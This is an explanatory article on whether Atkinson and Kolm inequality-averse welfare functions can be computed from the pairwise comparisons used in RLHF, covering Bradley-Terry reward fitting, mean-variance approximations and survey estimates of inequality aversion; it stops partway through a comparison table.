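# Can inequality-averse welfare be computed from pairwise human feedback? Atkinson and Kolm criteria, the second moment of utilities, and RLHF

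## Why an average reward hides inequality

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly language models, on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. Developers use it for qualities that most people recognise but nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is reasonable. Annotators read a model's responses and mark which they prefer, and training makes the preferred kind of response more likely.

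Annotators want different things, but RLHF usually pools their answers and fits a single score, the reward, to all of them. A response that suits everyone fairly well can end up with the same reward as one that half the annotators love and the other half find poor. In welfare economics, Anthony Atkinson and Serge-Christophe Kolm each devised a formula that can distinguish such cases, because it scores an outcome lower the more unevenly people benefit from it. Applying either formula to a language model requires information about how much each response is worth to different people, whereas RLHF mostly collects comparisons, in which an annotator picks one response over another. Researchers have only recently begun to work out mathematically how much of the missing information comparisons can supply.

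### From comparisons to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic procedure into three steps. First, the developer fine-tunes a pretrained language model on worked examples until it answers questions instead of just continuing text. Then annotators compare responses, and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that it writes responses that the reward model scores highly.

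Later RLHF systems followed the approach of OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes hiring about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. OpenAI trained the reward model on every pairwise comparison in these rankings, which is six for a ranking of four responses and 36 for a ranking of nine.

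The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It puts the probability that an annotator prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ at

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards win half the time each. A lead of 1 corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons, a lead of 2 to about 88%. To fit the reward model, the developer looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the average over all comparisons of

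$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y^{+}) - r(y^{-})\big)$$

with $y^{+}$ the response that the annotator chose and $y^{-}$ the one passed over. Only differences between rewards enter this loss. Adding 100 to every reward changes nothing, so the data cannot fix the zero point, and Ouyang and colleagues simply set it by convention: they shifted the rewards until the contractors' own model answers scored zero on average.

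In the third step the language model becomes a "policy", a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. Training seeks the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is needed because the reward only approximates what people want, and optimising it without restraint produces responses that score well for bad reasons. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact solution for an idealised policy that can take any probabilities. In the notation above, each response's new probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$. With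 $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies a response's odds against another by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so small errors in the reward can cause large differences in behaviour.

Lambert describes RLHF as now only one part of a longer sequence in this stage of training, in which reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, takes a growing share of the computing. Preference data are still used for qualities that no program can check, especially style and tone. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but solves the same optimisation problem, so it treats disagreement in the same way.

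### One score for people who disagree

The Bradley–Terry formula treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a shared reward. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Some of their disagreements may have been mistakes and others real differences of taste, but the data could seldom show which, because usually only one contractor labeled each comparison. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that where people disagree, "aligning to the average labeler preference may not be desirable."

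Later evidence suggests that annotators often disagree because their tastes differ. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgements behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Even after they set aside cases in which every annotator had only a slight preference, annotators disagreed about the better response on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. The researchers read samples of these disagreements by hand. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, with some annotators wanting detail and others brevity. Errors in a response, which one annotator might catch and another miss, were a factor in 14% and 24% respectively. The percentages for length and errors rest on small samples and on the researchers' interpretation of annotators' motives, but they are evidence against the idea that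 disagreement is mostly carelessness.

A reward model can hide disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's five-point ratings, after merging each item's ratings into one label. Where annotators agreed, the model's scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average. Where annotators had strong but opposite preferences, the scores still differed by 1.34 points. Bradley–Terry models behaved in much the same way, even when trained on every annotator's label. Many developers lose more information about disagreement by taking a majority vote before they fit a model, so that a 60–40 split is recorded as unanimous.

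Averages can also look reassuring while individual judgements diverge. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied MultiPref's two groups of annotators, crowdworkers and screened experts. Two experts looking at the same pair disagreed 50.1% of the time, a figure not directly comparable with InstructGPT's, since MultiPref also allowed ties. On pairs where each group was unanimous within itself, the experts and the crowdworkers named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet when Jha ranked six language models by their average success, both groups produced the same ranking. The reversals had cancelled out. (They would not always do so: by the same paper's estimate, a ranking of twenty models would almost certainly change with the group.)

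Fitting one reward to such data therefore combines different people's preferences, whether or not the developer thinks of it that way. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the annotator's identity "hidden context" because it shapes the answers but never reaches the reward model. They show that the preferences are combined by the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that scores each candidate by its average win rate against the others. At the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each response, averaged over its rivals, equals the average win rate in the data. Predicted win rates rise with the reward, so a response with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited data and that each response's score can be set independently, and a real reward model meets these conditions only roughly.

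A response can lose most pairwise comparisons and still have the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises high-school students on applying to college, and ask whether it should mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of its users come from richer families and find the information a small nuisance, with a utility of −1, while the other 20% get a utility of 10 from it. Mentioning the grant then has an average utility of $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ per user. But 80% of users prefer the response that omits it, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their votes gives the response that mentions the grant a reward about 1.4 lower.

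The fitted reward need not even be an average of what responses are worth to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks responses by their average worth if the part of that worth that varies from person to person is independent and identically distributed across responses. But then no response divides people more than any other, so the condition rules out the differences in inequality that Atkinson and Kolm wanted to measure.

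### Utilities, moments and a running example

Annotator $i$'s utility for a response $y$, written $u_i(y)$, measures how good the response is for that person. Researchers can't observe utility directly, so they infer what they can from choices. When an annotator compares $y$ with $y'$, the answer depends only on the utility difference, $u_i(y) - u_i(y')$. An annotator who makes no errors picks $y$ whenever the difference is positive, while one who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks $y$ with probability $\sigma(u_i(y) - u_i(y'))$.

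Suppose that, for the same question, response A gives every annotator a utility of 2, while response B gives half of them 3 and the other half 1. A might be a medium-length answer and B a long one, which some readers enjoy for its detail and others find tiresome. Halpern and colleagues use the same figures to show what an average leaves out.

| | Half the annotators | The other half | Mean | Second moment | Variance |
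|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Response B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The mean is the average utility. The second moment is the average of the squared utilities, which for B is $(9 + 1)/2 = 5$. The variance is the second moment minus the square of the mean, here $5 - 4 = 1$. Its square root is the standard deviation, which measures spread in the same units as utility. Once the mean is known, either the second moment or the variance determines the other.

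Half the annotators prefer A and half prefer B, so each wins 50% of the comparisons between them, and the best-fitting single reward scores them equally. This is also true when annotators' choices are noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one half picks B about 73% of the time and the other half about 27%, which still averages to 50%. Because the rewards are equal, the third step of RLHF doesn't change the starting model's odds between A and B.

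A language model can produce too many texts to list each annotator's utility for every one. Much of the theory, including *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026), therefore uses a linear utility model. A language model represents each text as a list of numbers, called its embedding. The linear model gives each annotator a list of the same length, called the type vector. The annotator's utility for a text is the inner product of the two lists, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products.

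The running example fits in two dimensions. Let the first coordinate stand for accuracy and the second for extra length, so that A is $(2, 0)$ and B is $(2, 1)$. Half the annotators have the type $(1, 1)$ and like length; the rest have the type $(1, -1)$ and dislike it. The inner products come out at 2 and 2 for A, and at 3 and 1 for B, as before. The average type is $(1, 0)$. The second moment of the types is a matrix $M$ that holds the average product of each pair of coordinates, and here it has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a response with embedding $\phi$, the second moment of utility is $\phi^{\top} M \phi$, which gives 4 for A and $4 + 1 = 5$ for B. The gain is generality: whoever knows the average type and $M$ can compute the mean and variance of utility for every response, including those no annotator has ever read. (Ge and colleagues also fix the length of every type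 vector at one, because a ranking reveals nothing about scale. Dividing both types here by $\sqrt{2}$ would satisfy them, and would shrink all the utilities by the same factor.)

### Choosing a welfare function

A social welfare function combines everyone's utilities into one number used to rank outcomes. The plain average is one such function, and it is no more neutral than the others. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that, in machine learning generally, optimising an unweighted average already means taking a position on how benefits should be distributed. In the running example, the position is that one annotator's gain of 1 exactly offsets another's loss of 1.

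Other welfare functions break the tie. Nash welfare multiplies utilities, so with one annotator from each half, A scores $2 \times 2 = 4$ and B scores $3 \times 1 = 3$. Risk-adjusted welfare, which Ge and colleagues use, subtracts a multiple $\alpha$ of the standard deviation from the mean, so A still scores 2 and B scores $2 - \alpha$. No amount of feedback can determine how large $\alpha$ should be, because that is an ethical choice.

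Giving some people more weight in the average requires knowing whose answers to weight, and preference data often leave that out. Rosenfeld and Xu build their welfare function on such weights, and Ouyang and colleagues suggested something similar for text that bears on a minority group. But collectors typically discard annotator identifiers, as Ge and colleagues note, so the only record of a person may be one choice between two responses, a single bit. The makers of major models also virtually stopped reporting on their annotators' backgrounds after 2022, according to an analysis cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025).

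### Two questions in one

Whether a developer can compute inequality-averse welfare from comparisons involves two separate questions. One is whether the welfare function can be calculated from only the mean and second moment of utilities. Risk-adjusted welfare can, by construction. This is less obvious for Atkinson's and Kolm's functions, because populations with the same mean and variance can look quite different. Suppose a response C gives 80% of annotators a utility of 2.5 and the remaining 20% a utility of 0. Its mean is 2 and its variance is 1, the same as B's, but B leaves nobody with less than 1. Someone who cares about inequality may well want to rank B and C differently.

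The other question is what the data can identify. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. If two different populations would give the same answers in the same proportions to every question, whatever distinguishes them is not identifiable, however many annotators are recruited. The zero point of utility is the simplest example, since an annotator with utilities of 3 and 2 makes the same choices as one with utilities of 103 and 102. Whether the second moment is also unidentifiable depends on what the developer collects from each annotator. The simplest design collects one comparison per person. A developer could also ask for a second comparison, a choice among three responses, or a grade. Other options are to measure how long each answer takes or to keep long records from known individuals.

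Knowing how much of the utility distribution a welfare function needs doesn't tell us how much the feedback reveals, or vice versa. A welfare function might need only the mean and variance and still be of no use, because the feedback doesn't determine the variance. If the feedback revealed the entire distribution, it would hardly matter how much of it the welfare function needed.

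## How Atkinson's and Kolm's welfare functions weigh inequality

Atkinson and Kolm devised their formulas for incomes, to answer a question that the economist Hugh Dalton had raised half a century earlier. Dalton's *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* (1920) opens with the observation that most people would like incomes to be less unequal but do not agree on how to measure inequality. Dalton proposed measuring it by how much welfare is lost because the same total income is not shared evenly. Atkinson turned this idea into a usable formula in 1970. Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969, but according to Aaberge et al. (2017), Atkinson heard of them only after a journal had accepted his own paper. The formula that economists now associate with Kolm comes from his work of 1976.

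### Transfers from the better off to the worse off

Both formulas satisfy the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle. As LIS (2017), a research centre for income data, explains it in an article on Atkinson's work, welfare rises when a richer person gives money to an otherwise identical poorer person and the average stays the same. (The transfer must not be so large that the two merely swap places.)

Applied to utilities, the transfer principle compares outcomes, because people cannot hand utility to one another. One outcome is better than another if the only difference is that a better-off person has less utility and a worse-off person has more by the same amount. Replacing response B with response A takes one unit from each annotator who had 3 and adds one for each annotator who had 1. The transfer principle therefore ranks A above B, even though their average utilities are equal.

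Many pairs of outcomes differ in more complicated ways, and Atkinson found a test for when the principle can still rank them. It uses the Lorenz curve, a graph of the share of the total that goes to the worst-off 10%, the worst-off 20% and so on. If two outcomes have the same average and one has the higher curve throughout, everyone who accepts the principle must prefer the one with the higher curve. If the curves cross, people who accept the principle may disagree. The curves cross for B and response C, which gives 80% of annotators a utility of 2.5 and the rest nothing. The worst-off fifth have 10% of the total utility under B and none under C, but the worst-off half have 25% under B and 37.5% under C. A judge who looks first at the worst off will choose B, while one who gives no credit for utility above 2.5 will choose C, because C then averages 2 and B averages 1.75.

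To rank such pairs, someone has to decide how much more the worst off matter. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) credits Atkinson with making this decision explicit. He attributed the value judgements to a hypothetical independent judge and summarised them in a welfare function.

### Two equally distributed equivalents

Both formulas express welfare as an equally distributed equivalent, the level of utility that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. Atkinson drew on research on risk, in which a cautious person values a gamble at less than its average payout. Similarly, someone who dislikes inequality values an unequal distribution at less than its mean.

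For $n$ people with utilities $u_1, \dots, u_n$, Atkinson's equivalent is

$$E_{\epsilon} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-\epsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\epsilon)}$$

where $\epsilon \geq 0$ is the inequality aversion. The formula breaks down at $\epsilon = 1$, but as $\epsilon$ approaches 1 it approaches the geometric mean, $(u_1 u_2 \cdots u_n)^{1/n}$, which fills the gap. Kolm's equivalent is

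$$K_{\kappa} = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\kappa u_i}\right)$$

with $\kappa > 0$ as the inequality aversion. Both calculations transform each utility, take the average and then undo the transformation. For response B at $\epsilon = 0.5$, the square roots of 3 and 1 are 1.73 and 1, their average is 1.37, and squaring that gives 1.87. For Kolm's formula at $\kappa = 1$, $e^{-3}$ and $e^{-1}$ are 0.050 and 0.368, their average is 0.209, and minus its logarithm is 1.57.

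| Welfare function | Value of response B | Weight of a small gain at utility 1, relative to one at utility 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.00 | 1 |
| Atkinson, $\epsilon = 0.5$ | 1.87 | 1.7 |
| Atkinson, $\epsilon = 1$ | 1.73 | 3 |
| Kolm, $\kappa = 1$ | 1.57 | 7.4 |
| Atkinson, $\epsilon = 2$ | 1.50 | 9 |
| Lowest utility | 1.00 | unlimited |

Response A scores 2 in every row because it gives everyone the same utility, 2. Both formulas approach the average as $\epsilon$ or $\kappa$ shrinks to zero. As either parameter grows without bound, they approach the utility of the worst-off person, the only person who counts in the egalitarian view that economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls.

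The last column shows the trade-off that each parameter implies. The weight of a small gain to an annotator with utility $u$ is proportional to $u^{-\epsilon}$ in Atkinson's formula and to $e^{-\kappa u}$ in Kolm's. At $\epsilon = 1$, a small gain counts three times as much for an annotator with utility 1 as for one with utility 3, so a judge with that parameter would accept a small change that lowered the second annotator's utility by almost three times as much as it raised the first's.

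The row for $\epsilon = 1$ is equivalent to Nash welfare, since taking the $n$th root of the product of utilities doesn't change the ranking of responses. Like many machine learning papers, *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) uses a parameter $q$ that equals $1 - \epsilon$ for Atkinson's family and $-\kappa$ for Kolm's. Nash welfare is $q = 0$ in Atkinson's family, and a lower $q$ means more aversion to inequality in both families.

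The Atkinson index, a common measure of income inequality, is one minus the ratio of the equivalent to the mean. For B at $\epsilon = 1$ it is $1 - 1.73/2$, or about 13%. That judge would consider an equal distribution with about 13% less total utility as good as B.

### Ratios and gaps

If everyone in a firm gets a 10% pay rise, a worker on 1,000 a month gains 100 and a manager on 5,000 gains 500. The manager still earns five times as much, but the gap between them has grown from 4,000 to 4,400. Whether inequality has increased depends on whether it is measured by the ratio or the gap. Economists call measures based on the ratio relative, or "rightist", and those based on the gap absolute, or "leftist". *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare* reports that most researchers take the relative view, and that Kolm also proposed "centrist" measures in between.

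Atkinson's formula reflects the relative view. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number multiplies the equivalent by that number, so the ranking of outcomes doesn't change. Kolm's formula reflects the absolute view, and adding the same number to every utility doesn't change its ranking. Each ranking can change under the other operation. Suppose a response D gives everyone 1.8. Atkinson's formula with $\epsilon = 1$ and Kolm's with $\kappa = 1$ both rank D above B. Now add 100 to all the utilities. Kolm's values become 101.8 for D and 101.57 for B, so D still ranks first. But Atkinson's value for B is now 101.995, so B overtakes D, because the difference between 103 and 101 is negligible in relative terms.

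Dividing all the original utilities by 10 has the opposite effect. Atkinson's values shrink to 0.18 for D and 0.173 for B, which keeps their order, while Kolm's become 0.18 for D and 0.195 for B, which reverses it. Multiplying $\kappa$ by 10 would restore the original order. A value of $\kappa$ therefore has no meaning until the unit of utility is fixed, just as a value of $\epsilon$ has none until the zero is fixed. Comparisons can't reveal a zero, and Kolm's formula only partly avoids this problem. Its ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only if everyone's utilities shift by the same amount, whereas comparisons leave a separate unknown shift for each annotator.

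### From incomes to utilities

Income has a natural zero and is rarely negative, but utility has no natural zero, and Atkinson's formula gives nonsense when utilities are negative. For example, the geometric mean of −1 and −4 is 2, a positive score for an outcome that is bad for both people. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, points out that nearly all the welfare functions that satisfy the standard axioms need nonnegative inputs, and that machine learning offers no clearly neutral way to turn a loss, the quantity that training minimises, into a utility. RLHF has a similar problem, because InstructGPT's convention for the zero point gave a negative reward to any response that scored below the contractors' average. A developer could add a constant to make every reward positive, but the choice of constant would affect the ranking, as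 it did for B and D.

Ratios of utility are meaningful only if people's utilities share a zero and a unit. Nebel (2024) calls this an interpersonal ratio scale and considers it the strongest scale on which anyone could plausibly measure welfare.

Utilities near zero also cause trouble. If one annotator has a utility of 3 and another has 0, the geometric mean is 0. Raising the second utility to 0.01, a change no survey could detect, raises the mean to 0.17. Cousins gives Nash welfare as an example of a welfare function whose estimates are statistically unstable. Pardeshi and colleagues bound how much errors in estimated utilities can affect the welfare estimate. If each person's estimated utility is off by at most some amount, Kolm's equivalent is also off by at most that amount. For Atkinson's family, their bound is larger by a factor equal to the highest possible utility divided by the lowest.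 Utilities inferred from choices are rough estimates at best, so this is a practical advantage of Kolm's formula.

The parameter also changes meaning when the formula is applied to utilities instead of incomes. With incomes, setting $\epsilon = 1$ ranks distributions by the average logarithm of income. Someone who believes that utility is the logarithm of income, because an extra pound matters less to the rich, would get the same ranking by averaging utilities, without caring how equally people share them. When the inputs are already utilities, the diminishing value of money can't explain an aversion to inequality, so any aversion is a moral preference for the worse off. A developer who borrowed a value of $\epsilon$ from research on incomes might therefore count the diminishing value of money twice.

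Income also describes a person's overall resources, while an annotator's utility for a response may cover only the effect of reading it. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant has a utility of −1 for 80% of users and 10 for the rest. Kolm's formula at $\kappa = 1$ scores that response −0.78 and scores the response that omits the grant 0. The formula therefore favours omitting the information, at the expense of the poorer students, because on these figures the worst-off people are the richer users who had to read an irrelevant sentence. It would protect the people who are worst off in life only if the utilities included how well off each person was to begin with.

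### How much inequality aversion people report

Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked people how they weigh inequality in utility itself, whereas most earlier surveys had asked about income. They measured utility as life satisfaction on the 0–10 scale used in many national surveys. In August 2025, the polling company YouGov put their questions to a representative sample of 2,068 UK adults. Respondents first rated their own lives, then judged how important it was to raise someone else's satisfaction by one point from different starting levels. The researchers fixed the value of a move from 2 to 3 at 100, and respondents gave each of the seven higher steps a value from 0 to 100.

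| Starting level | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 100 (fixed) | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Atkinson, $\epsilon = 0.48$ | 100 | 82 | 72 | 64 | 59 | 55 | 51 | 49 |
| Kolm, $\kappa = 0.1$ | 100 | 90 | 82 | 74 | 67 | 61 | 55 | 50 |

The median respondent thus valued a one-point gain for someone at 2 about twice as highly as one for someone at 9. Layard and Oparina fitted Atkinson's formula to the individual answers and estimated $\epsilon$ at 0.48, with a standard error of 0.013. With that $\epsilon$, response B is worth about 1.87. The two lower rows of the table give the weights each formula implies when the first step has a weight of 100. Kolm's formula with $\kappa = 0.1$ per point fits the medians at least as well as Atkinson's does. The comparison isn't fair, because Layard and Oparina's regression did not force the curve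 through 100 at the first step, but the medians give little reason to prefer either formula.

The standard error understates how uncertain the figure is. Including the fixed first step in the regression lowers the estimate to 0.39, and using means instead of medians raises it to 0.62. Layard and Oparina also dropped 353 answers of zero, because zero has no logarithm; keeping them in gives 0.42. The questions made no sense at all to 21% of respondents, and in this group the estimate was −0.10, because they tended to give every step the same value. Among the 27% who said the questions made complete sense, it was 0.61. Layard and Oparina infer that 0.48 may be too low as a measure of what the public wants.

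Another weakness is that the scale's zero is a convention. If the survey had numbered the same levels from 1 to 11, the first and last medians alone would imply an $\epsilon$ of about 0.59 instead of 0.47.

Estimates of inequality aversion also depend on how the question is asked. Layard and Oparina compare their results with those of Crispin Cooper and colleagues, who offered 300 UK adults gambles between levels of life satisfaction. If raising someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, then raising someone from 8 to 10 is worth between about 2 and 13 based on the gambles, but over 50 based on Layard and Oparina's direct question. Research on incomes shows a similar divide. Estimates are usually between 0.1 and 0.5 when people judge transfers from rich to poor, but range from 1 to more than 3 when they choose between whole societies. Estimates also varied with respondents' own life satisfaction.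 Those who rated their lives at 10 had an estimated $\epsilon$ of 0.14, compared with more than 0.5 for those at 4 or below.

A developer can therefore treat 0.48 as, at most, a sign that people want to give some extra weight to the worse off. Respondents were thinking about policies for people with miserable or contented lives, and they might not apply the same weights to readers who find a chatbot's answer too long.

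### Harsanyi's case for the plain average

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 against any inequality aversion over utility. He assumed that individuals choose between gambles in line with expected utility theory, so their utilities can be scaled to make the utility of a gamble the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. He required moral judgements about gambles to follow the same theory, and added a principle that *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) calls ex-ante Pareto. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

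These assumptions rule out inequality aversion, as a coin toss between two annotators shows. On heads, the first annotator gets a utility of 3 and the second gets 1; on tails, they swap. Each has an expected utility of 2, which is what response A would give them for certain, so by ex-ante Pareto the toss is as good as A. By expected utility theory, the value of the toss is the average of the values of its two outcomes. If it makes no moral difference which annotator gets the 3, those outcomes are equally good, so each is as good as the toss and therefore as good as A. An unequal outcome is then no worse than an equal one with the same average utility.

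Harsanyi's general theorem yields a weighted sum of utilities, and the weights can differ between people because the theorem does not assume that people are interchangeable. To get equal weights, he relied on impartiality. In a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, he imagines someone with the same chance of being put in anyone's place, and concludes that this person's welfare function is "equal to the arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals".

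Prioritarians, who believe that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, can reject ex-ante Pareto. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers who accept the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain but not for gambles. Everybody knows before the coin toss that one annotator will end up with 1. If what matters is how people's lives actually go, it matters little that each of them had good prospects beforehand. Atkinson's and Kolm's formulas both fit this view, because they add up a transformed utility for each person, and how much one person's gain counts relative to another's does not depend on how anyone else is doing. They also never reward levelling down. Cutting the better-off half of B's annotators from 3 to 1 would make everyone equal, but the result would score 1 under both formulas, lower than B. An egalitarian who thinks inequality is bad in itself might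 see some good in that change.

One can accept Harsanyi's premises and still object that his utilities, which come from choices between gambles, need not be proportional to well-being. The philosopher John Broome calls this the standard objection. Suppose two people's levels of well-being are 9 and 1, and both are cautious enough about risk that their utilities are the square roots, 3 and 1. Adding up these utilities gives the same ranking as applying Atkinson's formula to well-being at $\epsilon = 0.5$. Harsanyi's theorem would then rule out inequality aversion over utilities but require it over well-being. The utilities that a developer infers from pairwise comparisons are different again, because under the Bradley–Terry model their scale reflects how consistently people choose, so neither Harsanyi's theorem nor a survey of life satisfaction applies to them directly.

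A more egalitarian reply, going back to Peter Diamond in 1967, is that moral judgements need not follow expected utility theory. Tossing a coin for the 3 seems fairer than just giving it to one of the annotators, so the toss could be better than either outcome. Response A, which is as good as the toss, could then be better than B. In 1992, Epstein and Segal developed this idea into a welfare function that is quadratic in people's expected utilities. If such a function treats everyone alike, it depends on those utilities only through their mean and second moment.

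## When the mean and variance are enough

Atkinson's and Kolm's formulas are not quadratic, so the mean and variance of utility do not generally determine their value. An approximation based on the mean and variance is often close, and for some populations it is exact. It is least accurate when a few people get very little from a response, which is the case an inequality-averse developer most wants to detect.

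### A penalty proportional to the variance

Let $f$ be the function that each formula applies to utilities before averaging them. For Atkinson's formula, $f(u)$ can be $u^{1-\epsilon}/(1-\epsilon)$, or the logarithm when $\epsilon = 1$. For Kolm's, it can be $-e^{-\kappa u}$. Write $m$ for the mean utility and $v$ for the variance. Close to the mean, a parabola is a good substitute for $f$:

$$f(u) \approx f(m) + f'(m)(u - m) + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(m)(u - m)^2$$

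Averaging over annotators removes the middle term, because deviations from the mean cancel out, and turns $(u-m)^2$ into $v$. The average of $f$ is therefore about $f(m) + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(m)\,v$. The equally distributed equivalent, $w$, is the utility at which $f(w)$ equals this average. Since $w$ is usually not far from $m$, a straight line is accurate enough for $f(w)$, which is about $f(m) + f'(m)(w - m)$. Setting the two expressions equal gives

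$$w \approx m + \frac{f''(m)}{f'(m)} \cdot \frac{v}{2}$$

The ratio $f''(m)/f'(m)$ is $-\epsilon/m$ for Atkinson's formula and $-\kappa$ for Kolm's, so

$$E_{\epsilon} \approx m - \frac{\epsilon v}{2m}, \qquad K_{\kappa} \approx m - \frac{\kappa v}{2}$$

Response B (3 for half the annotators, 1 for the rest) has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. For the Atkinson criterion at $\epsilon = 1$, the approximation is $2 - 1/4 = 1.75$, compared with a true value of 1.73. For the Kolm criterion at $\kappa = 1$, it is $2 - 1/2 = 1.5$, compared with a true value of 1.57.

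The same calculation is a standard result about risk. Pratt's *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (1964, reprinted 2013) concerns the risk premium, the amount a cautious person would give up to swap a gamble for a certain payment. For a small gamble, the premium is about half the variance multiplied by the absolute risk aversion, $-f''/f'$. If we replace the gamble's possible outcomes with different people's utilities, the premium becomes the amount of average utility a judge would give up for equality.

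In these terms, Kolm's $\kappa$ is a constant absolute aversion. Atkinson's $\epsilon$ is a constant relative aversion, meaning absolute aversion multiplied by the level of utility, which *Comparing Income Distributions* notes is similar to relative risk aversion. This is why the mean appears in the denominator of Atkinson's penalty but not in Kolm's. Under Atkinson's formula, a variance of 1 reduces welfare one tenth as much around a mean of 20 as around a mean of 2. Inequality measures have also been applied to risk, as in *Unequal returns* (Fischer and Lundtofte, 2020), which applied Atkinson's index to the returns on financial assets.

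### Exact cases

Kolm's formula has an exact expansion that shows what the approximation leaves out. It begins

$$K_{\kappa} = m - \frac{\kappa v}{2} + \frac{\kappa^2 c_3}{6} - \cdots$$

where $c_3$ is the third cumulant, the average cubed deviation from the mean. It is negative when a minority does much worse than everyone else and positive when a minority does much better. Later terms involve higher cumulants, which describe finer details of the distribution's shape. In a normal distribution, every cumulant after the second is zero. If utilities are normally distributed, Kolm's equivalent is therefore exactly $m - \kappa v/2$, however large $\kappa$ is.

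Under the linear utility model, if annotators' type vectors are jointly normal, their utilities for any response are normal too, so the formula is exact for every response. Ge and colleagues give all type vectors the same length, which rules out an exactly normal distribution, but types spread evenly over many dimensions would come close. Types that fall into two camps, such as the annotators who like and dislike long responses in the running example, would not be close to normal.

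Atkinson's formula has its exact case when utilities are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed. The equivalent is then

$$E_{\epsilon} = m\left(1 + \frac{v}{m^2}\right)^{-\epsilon/2}$$

With a mean of 2, a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 1$, this gives 1.79. The earlier approximation gives 1.75, which is slightly off even here because it is only a first-order expansion of this expression in the variance. Lognormality is also harder to reconcile with the linear model, because a sum of lognormal quantities is not generally lognormal. If utilities are lognormal for two responses, they will usually not be lognormal for a third response whose embedding is the sum of the first two.

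More generally, the mean and variance are enough to compute any welfare function if the developer knows the shape of the distribution and lacks only its centre and width. But they contain no information about the shape, so the developer would have to learn it from other data or assume it.

Some measures need no assumption about shape because their definitions involve only the mean and variance. One is the generalized entropy index of order 2, a common measure of income inequality. It equals half the squared coefficient of variation, where the coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

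$$\mathrm{GE}_2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sqrt{v}}{m}\right)^2 = \frac{v}{2m^2}$$

Atkinson's approximation equals $m(1 - \epsilon\,\mathrm{GE}_2)$, so a developer who uses it computes an established inequality index exactly, though not the one Atkinson proposed.

A quadratic $f$ also makes the mean and variance enough for any distribution, but a concave quadratic decreases past its peak. McGraw Hill's *Utility theory*, a teaching text on investment, calls it unrealistic to suppose that people prefer less wealth to more beyond some level. In a welfare function, the same flaw means that a gain to someone already well off can count as a loss to society.

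### Three responses with the same mean and variance

Response C gives 80% of annotators a utility of 2.5 and the other 20% a utility of 0. Suppose a new response, E, gives 80% of them a utility of 1.5 and the other 20% a utility of 4. E mirrors C, with the smaller group 2 above the mean instead of 2 below it. Both have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, like B, so each approximation gives all three the same score.

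| | Utilities | Third cumulant | Atkinson, $\epsilon = 0.5$ | Atkinson, $\epsilon = 1$ | Kolm, $\kappa = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response B | 3 for 50%, 1 for 50% | 0 | 1.87 | 1.73 | 1.57 |
| Response C | 2.5 for 80%, 0 for 20% | −1.5 | 1.60 | 0 | 1.33 |
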